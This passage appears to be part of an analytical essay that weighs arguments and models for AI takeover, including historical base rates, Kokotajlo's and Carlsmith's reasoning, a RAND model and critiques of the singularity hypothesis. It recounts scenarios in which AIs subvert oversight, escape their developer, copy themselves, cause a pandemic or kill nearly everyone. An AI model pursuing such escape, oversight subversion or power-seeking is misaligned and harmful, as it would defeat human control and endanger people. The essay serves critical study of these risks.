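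Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But the Spaniards also failed quite often. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico. In 1539 Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men into what is now the southeastern United States, and the survivors left four years later without founding a colony. Francisco de Montejo's first invasion of Yucatán in the late 1520s failed too, and the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. None of these regions had a single emperor whose capture could paralyse the rest, which may be why they were harder to conquer.

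### Two base rates

Laplace's rule estimates a probability from a few cases, starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimated chance that the next case succeeds is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no cases, the estimate is one half.

The table applies the rule to technological leads between great powers and to Spanish invasions in the Americas, each counted in two ways. The great-power leads are Britain's industrial lead and the first atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb, satellite and crewed spaceflight.

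| Cases counted | Decisive | Total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power leads | 0 | 5 | 1/7, or 14% |
| Great-power leads, if the nuclear monopoly was decisive but unused | 1 | 5 | 2/7, or 29% |
| Mexico and Peru | 2 | 2 | 3/4, or 75% |
| Mexico and Peru, plus the expeditions of Narváez, de Soto and Montejo | 2 | 5 | 3/7, or 43% |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. With so few cases, each estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption. If great-power leads had a 30% chance of becoming decisive, five failures in a row would happen about one time in six. The cases aren't independent either, since four of the five great-power leads come from the US-Soviet rivalry. Success also means dominating the world in the first two rows but conquering one region in the last two. So none of these figures is a reasonable forecast of AI takeover.

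These historical cases are more useful for showing what would make a takeover more likely. If several rivals have AI of similar quality, the contest would look more like those between the great powers, which often caught up with one another within a few years. If one AI suddenly gained abilities that nobody else had, the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru would be better comparisons.

Even an enormous technological lead doesn't guarantee conquest. Mateusz cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where tens to hundreds of people with Stone Age technology have violently resisted contact with outsiders. But as he acknowledges, industrialised countries have little to gain there. An AI that needed land, electricity or computers would have much more reason to fight.

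### Whether a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in AI capability, contrary to the common view that rivals would keep up. He assumed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world.

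His argument begins with the claim that a 30-year lead would have been decisive several times in the past 300 years, because the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so one AI project might well have one.

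Comparing armies 30 years apart is hard because the later army would need fuel and spare parts that the earlier world couldn't make enough of. But the more serious problem is how the leader would stay ahead.

Kokotajlo answered that the leading project could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would always have the most ideas. Britain had failed to keep its discoveries secret, but he thought a company could guard its secrets better than a whole economy could. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Investors or a government could support the leading project for perhaps five years while it sold little or nothing.

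He later found a mistake that his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose AI projects discover 100 useful ideas a year, so a three-year lead is worth 300 ideas and a 30-year lead 3,000. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead is worth 3,000 ideas, as much as a 30-year lead was before. But a project that started 300 ideas ahead doesn't automatically gain the other 2,700, and its rivals can now discover 300 ideas in less than four months.

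Whether the leader keeps its three-year lead depends on where the faster progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The projects behave this way if each makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret. If 90% of progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

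He concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a strong automatic force works against a decisive lead when many groups contribute to progress. He still believes that a 30-year lead would have been decisive after the Industrial Revolution and that AI could produce a decisive lead gradually. He thinks a company would probably gain one if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He doesn't derive the 30%, so it is best read as a guess.

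Automating AI research could weaken the force he identified. A company with millions of AI researchers would depend much less on outside discoveries and have strong reasons not to publish its own. Its lead would be most likely to last if the returns to research effort were high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo was criticising, agreed that a major country could pull ahead this way and win a war, but he thought this much less plausible for a company.

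### RAND's model of economic dominance

Because history has so few comparable cases, another approach is to model what would make a lead grow or shrink. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, imagines two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Apart from a temporary head start, the gap in quality changes according to this equation:

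change in quality gap = *λ* × quality gap + *β* × deployment gap

If *λ* is negative, copying and imitation reduce the leader's advantage. At −0.15, they would initially close about 15% of the gap per year. If *λ* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower does, so the gap widens by itself. The other term, *β*, represents what the leader learns by using AI more widely.

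A lead can also grow when *λ* is negative. Better AI raises the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. The leader can then use more AI, learn from it and earn still more. If this feedback widens the gap until the follower can't realistically catch up, Sytsma calls the result a *decisive economic advantage*. To measure severity, he counts how often the leader becomes 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. To reach that ratio from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

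Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs, so Sytsma ran it with 4,000 random combinations. Roughly 40% to 60% of runs reached a hundredfold gap, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In about 20% of runs, the lead disappeared naturally. In the rest, the gap grew but was usually modest, with the leader about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

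Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *λ*, meaning that progress at the frontier reinforced itself. The other 82 reached that gap through accumulation alone, and the main cause was reinvestment in hardware in 80 of them and learning from deployment in two. An article about the model, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took around three years.

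The 40% to 60% figure depends heavily on the values Sytsma allowed, so it isn't a probability that AI will produce such dominance. He drew *λ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built a self-reinforcing advantage for the leader into about 62% of the runs (2,500). Around 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 20% chance would get an overall figure of about 20% from the same results.

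The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma based it on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could accelerate software progress. He then assumed that half of that progress would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speedup would remain as a gap after rivals had copied what they could.

The results on how a follower could respond are more informative because they compare the two mechanisms directly. Sytsma tested a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then imposed strong restrictions on the leader's research and hardware. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases driven by accumulation but only 12% of those driven by self-reinforcing progress. Acting earlier worked better in both kinds of case.

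The model has only two blocs, so other countries can't ally with the follower or sell technology to both sides. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people keep control of AI, so it describes one group of people getting ahead of another. Applying it to an AI takeover would require further assumptions.

Above all, the model measures income rather than military power. If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's, spending 10% of it on military hardware would amount to ten times the follower's entire income, so the follower could hardly win an arms race. But the follower might still deter an attack. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance.

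### How far human conquests resemble an AI takeover

Every case in these reference classes involves people fighting people, and an AI would differ from a human conqueror in ways that both help and hurt it. An AI could copy itself wherever it had enough computers, while Cortés couldn't turn 500 soldiers into five million. It would also have learned a great deal about its opponents from their writing before any conflict began, whereas Cortés arrived knowing very little about Mexico. And it might be much more intelligent than its opponents, an advantage the Spaniards didn't have over the Aztecs.

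But an AI would begin on its opponents' hardware, so they could switch it off, which the Aztecs couldn't do to Cortés. Governments might also have other AI systems to defend them, while the Aztecs had no Spanish army of their own. And people today can share a warning within hours. Pizarro could ambush the Inca emperor in 1532 partly because the Incas hadn't learned from what had happened in Mexico 13 years earlier.

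The conquests therefore provide very little evidence about the probability of an AI takeover, but good evidence about how a weaker force can win. Cortés needed only enough power to be a valuable ally in an existing conflict, not more power than all of Mexico. Kokotajlo imagines an AI similarly helping one side win a human war as its adviser, after which that side finds that the AI is in charge.

The Tlaxcalans had understandable reasons to help Cortés. They knew the Aztecs as enemies and could see that the Spaniards were few and needed their help. After the victory, Spain broke its treaties with its allies and took control of the whole region. A government that feared a rival country more than its own AI could make the same mistake.

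## Which premises the main risk arguments defend and which they assume

History doesn't settle whether advanced AI could overpower humanity, so people who think it could have to argue mainly from the properties of AI. None of the best-known arguments defends all seven bridging premises. Some writers make arguments that don't need a particular premise, and others assume one and offer little support for it.

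Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. In Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes, AIs no smarter than people win because there are so many of them. Carlsmith considers AI systems that seek power in ways their developers never intended. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a company that automates its own research and may lose control of the AI it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing control without a fight. Chan and colleagues ask what would follow from automating AI research.

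The table shows how each text treats each premise. "Evidence" means the text offers data or research, however weak. "Scenario" covers analogies, general reasoning and imagined events. "Assumed" means the argument depends on the premise but the text hardly defends it.

| Text | 1. AI does AI research | 2. Progress speeds itself up | 3. Autonomous agents | 4. Copies act together | 5. Intelligence wins conflicts | 6. Physical power | 7. Wealth becomes power |
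|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Assumed | Evidence | Scenario | Scenario | Scenario | Scenario | Not needed |
| Cold Takes | Not needed | Not needed | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed | Scenario | Scenario |
| Carlsmith | Not needed | Not needed | Scenario | Not needed | Assumed | Scenario | Scenario |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Evidence | Evidence | Scenario | Scenario | Scenario | Scenario | Scenario |
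| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Not needed | Not needed | Evidence | Scenario | Scenario | Scenario | Not needed |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Not needed | Not needed | Scenario | Not needed | Not needed | Assumed | Evidence |
| Chan and colleagues | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed |

All seven arguments need AI to have physical power, and none includes much data showing that AI could get it. The premise that greater intelligence wins conflicts is no better supported, though two of the arguments don't need it. Data on AI research is much easier to find, because AI companies can measure how much of their research AI does.

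The entries that count Kokotajlo and colleagues and Chan and colleagues as offering evidence for the first premise are debatable, because both groups argue directly that AI will do AI research, without starting from AI that does most paid work. The fictional company in *AI 2027* "focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research", so it doesn't have to automate other jobs, such as accountancy, first.

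Chan and colleagues' evidence on agents shows that companies already delegate research to AI, but not that the AI has lasting goals of its own. They cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that copies of an AI act together. On conflict, they warn that far superior AI could make checks on power useless, but they don't show that an AI that excels at research would also out-think an army's planners.

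Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI copies to act together, because people could lose control to many AIs that compete with each other. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI to seize any machines, but it does require machines that can replace soldiers and police, which they mostly take for granted.

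### From coding to takeover in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped it and started over many times. The main company is the fictional OpenBrain. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than without AI. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, by August one that does AI research better than any human, and by the end of the year a superintelligence.

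Eli Lifland explained the first link in this chain on the Lawfare podcast. He and his co-authors hypothesise that an AI as good as the best human programmer, but much faster and cheaper, would make research significantly more productive.

Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes two kinds of bottleneck in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. A shortage of compute could slow AI progress, while factory construction and regulation could slow AI's effect on the economy. If both are serious, AI gets a little smarter, automates a few more chip factories, uses the chips to get smarter still, and takes decades to transform the world. In *AI 2027*, progress comes mainly from better software, so OpenBrain can reach superintelligence before the wider economy has changed much.

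Speed also makes OpenBrain's lead valuable, although its rivals are only three to nine months behind.

The later steps are about control. OpenBrain becomes a company of AIs with fewer and fewer human managers, who understand less and less of what goes on. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 begins to subvert their oversight and prepares to shape its successor. In the first of two endings, "race", OpenBrain carries on, and its AI wins the government's trust, gets a robot economy built, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, "slowdown", OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and develops AI it can trust, and a small group of people stays in charge.

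*AI 2027* describes its goal as "predictive accuracy" but acknowledges that much of the scenario is guesswork. Its published forecasts concentrate on how quickly research could accelerate. They give much less support for the claim that a superintelligence could win over a government or run an industrial build-up, though the race ending depends on both. The scenario's two endings start from nearly the same events, and which one follows depends heavily on whether a few people decide to slow down. Even within the story, then, superintelligence doesn't make a takeover inevitable.

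### The dispute over the singularity hypothesis

According to the *singularity hypothesis*, AI that improves itself will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until it is far beyond any human and decides what happens to humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
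- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process.
- Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that chips produce, eventually slow any improvement in hardware.
- Performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

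He also examines Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom divides *optimization power*, the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI, by *recalcitrance*, the effort each unit of improvement takes. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence, starting at 1. If people contribute one unit of effort, the AI contributes *I* units and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, then

dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I

Bostrom chooses *k* so that people working without the AI's help would double its intelligence every 18 months. With the AI helping, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before 18 months, the point at which the formula gives infinity.

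This result depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes. If it stayed constant, the AI would start improving at the same speed but take about 13 years to become a thousand times as intelligent. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to *I*, the same gain would take more than 2,000 years.

Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by pointing to Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and supposes that roughly constant effort produced this growth. Thorstad answers that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so improvements were getting harder. He adds that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence, since they grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

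This objection is strong against Bostrom's figures but weaker against the newer arguments, because the estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. A commenter on *Summary*, a condensed version of Thorstad's paper on the EA Forum, makes the same point and adds that the argument doesn't need a measure of intelligence, only "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour from AI than from humans".

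That reply makes the second premise easier to defend, but the argument then depends more on the fourth, because the AIs doing the labour would have to work together, or at least follow someone's orders.

Participants in the same discussion disagree about how long the acceleration must last. One commenter thinks a few days could be enough, because humans lose control once they are no longer the most intelligent agents. A defender of the paper answers that a short burst might resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Both could be right, depending on how far AI is from strategic superiority when the burst begins. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, calling the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but considering it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can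 do in ways that matter for safety.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects more broadly that sixty years of effort have produced no sustained, autonomous self-improvement. In the experiments it cites, AI systems made modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. That record looks less decisive now than it did in 2025, because METR has since found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the speedup to AI. But people and growing amounts of hardware contributed throughout, so nobody has yet seen AI sustain its own improvement autonomously.

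### Arguments that don't need an explosion

Thorstad welcomes arguments for the danger that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, but thinks they face three extra difficulties. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up, so it is harder to see how one AI could dominate the world. If AI is less powerful, the argument has to show that its ordinary abilities are enough to cause a catastrophe. And if the danger is further away, there is less reason to act now.

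Carlsmith's argument largely avoids the first hurdle, because many AIs could disempower people together. The third has become less of a problem as forecast dates have moved closer. But the second is serious. Carlsmith lists means an AI might use, including hacking, money, hired people, social influence and weapons, but Thorstad objects that Carlsmith doesn't show how they would add up to disempowering humanity.

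Carlsmith more or less accepts that this step is difficult, calling the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". He notes that outperforming the best individual workers doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations with the best technology. He can imagine people containing AI systems even after those systems steal money, manipulate people on a large scale and take control of infrastructure. Each such incident might also lead to recalls, new laws or international bans that make the next one harder.

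Other writers on AI risk often focus on whether AI would want power. Hadshar lists permanent disempowerment as a separate step, but her review of the evidence covers only misalignment and power-seeking. She found the evidence on these "concerning but inconclusive". The six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk, and she notes that none was a sceptic. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, also treat seeking power and obtaining it as separate questions. Evidence about an AI's motives isn't enough to establish whether it would obtain power.

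Karnofsky does the reverse. He sets motives aside and openly assumes that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He uses this assumption to explain how AIs could find somewhere safe from shutdown, why AIs that people use for defence wouldn't help much, and how the final attack could defeat the rest of the world.

He then argues that anyone who accepts his conclusion should already be worried, before hearing why AI might attack. Few things could end civilisation if they tried, so he thinks people considering whether such a thing is dangerous should ask "Why wouldn't it be?" That is a sensible reason for caution, but anyone who wants a probability still has to estimate separately how likely the copies are to cooperate.

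### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares cover both motive and ability. They start by noting that companies train AI instead of designing it line by line, so nobody writes its goals directly. Training rewards success, which they think favours systems that pursue goals tenaciously. But these needn't be the goals the trainers had in mind. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, for example, and people later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A superintelligence with an equally unexpected goal would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live.

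*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies mostly on analogy to defend the claim that a superintelligent AI would win a conflict with humanity. Nobody can predict which moves a top chess program will make against an amateur, but anyone can predict that it will win. The book also uses the example of Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive. An Aztec who suggested that the strangers might have sticks that kill people at a distance would have been right, even though the idea would have sounded absurd.

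Both comparisons are good reasons not to judge the danger only by the attacks people can think of, but they are weaker evidence about who would win. A chess game starts with equal armies, and even a superb program would lose to a decent player if it started with only a king and a few pawns. An AI might begin in a position like that, on hardware that people own and can switch off. Cortés had guns but still needed tens of thousands of local allies.

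The book also contains a scenario in which an AI called Sable, not yet superintelligent, escapes from the company that trained it. It gets money, runs many copies of itself and finds people to do physical work for it. Then it causes a pandemic, and people give AI more computing power in the hope of cures. The scenario fills in some of what the analogies leave out by showing how people might give an AI the resources it lacks. Like any such story, it shows that the steps are consistent with each other, but not how likely they are.

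### Defining dangerous AI

Carlsmith includes skill at tasks like military strategy or hacking in his definition of the systems he is concerned with. He doesn't try to show that AI able to do most jobs would also have such skills. The definition also doesn't show when these systems will exist. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that it will be possible and affordable to build them by 2070.

The forecasts Carlsmith cites in support are about slightly different outcomes. Cotra's model gave more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. Forecasters on Metaculus gave 54% for machines as intelligent as humans by 2040. In a survey of experts, the median chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. The same experts gave only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by then, and Carlsmith warns against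 putting much weight on such inconsistent answers.

An AI that did every task better than people would make a better general than any human, so a forecast of that AI would cover strategic ability, while a forecast of AI that does most paid work would not. If someone arrives at 65% by thinking about the automation of jobs, they are still assuming, without saying so, that economic ability brings strategic ability with it.

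Carlsmith's argument also leaves some of the gap to a later premise. His definition requires systems to beat the best humans at only some important tasks. AI already out-argues elite debaters in text, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, yet it plainly can't overpower humanity. Carlsmith's later premise that power-seeking AI would disempower nearly everyone therefore has to cover both whether the AI is strong enough to win and whether people stop it in time.

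Yudkowsky and Soares set a much higher standard. They use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, a mind far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning where improvement is possible. If such a mind existed, its skill at strategy would need little further argument. But the higher the standard, the less a forecast about office work helps predict when AI will meet it.

The "if" in their title means that the book's main claim can be true even if nobody ever builds such an AI. But their proposal to halt development worldwide makes sense only if companies have a real chance of building one. They argue that nobody knows how much more progress that would take, so it is reckless to find out. This is a good argument for caution if the danger is as great as they think, but it doesn't show that automating most jobs would bring AI close to superintelligence.

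### Combining the premises

Carlsmith puts a probability on each step of his argument, assuming the earlier steps have happened, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
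| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He published the estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Expecting AI to arrive sooner can't explain the whole change. Even if the first probability rose to 100%, the total would be only 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about later steps or about routes the list leaves out.

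Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also warns that long lists of premises can make an estimate artificially low, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, but this is only mild reassurance because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

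People also make mistakes when they forget that premises tend to be true together. Suppose a takeover needs three premises, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%. Now suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each premise has an 80% chance if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three hold is now the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%.

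The table continues the example by adding a second route with three premises of its own, which raises the total further. It then adds a seventh premise that both routes need but nobody mentioned, which lowers the total. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| One route, independent premises | 12.5% |
| One route, correlated premises | 26% |
| Two routes, correlated premises | 39% |
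| Both routes also need an unstated premise with an independent 50% chance | 19% |
| The unstated premise is correlated with the others | 31% |

If only one route needed the unstated premise, and that route was correlated with the others, the total would fall only to 36%. Leaving out a premise therefore matters most when every route depends on it, as all seven arguments depend on physical power.

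Carlsmith deliberately leaves out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so the chance that someone uses AI to seize control would add to his total. He also leaves out power-seeking AI that doesn't quite fit his premises, for which he would add a percentage point or two.

A reader could also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith lists coordination between AI copies among the things that could help AI win, so his 40% for disempowerment presumably already allows for the chance that they don't coordinate. Someone who thinks copies are unlikely to act together should therefore become much less confident in Karnofsky's conclusion, somewhat less confident in Carlsmith's, and no less confident in Kulveit and colleagues'.
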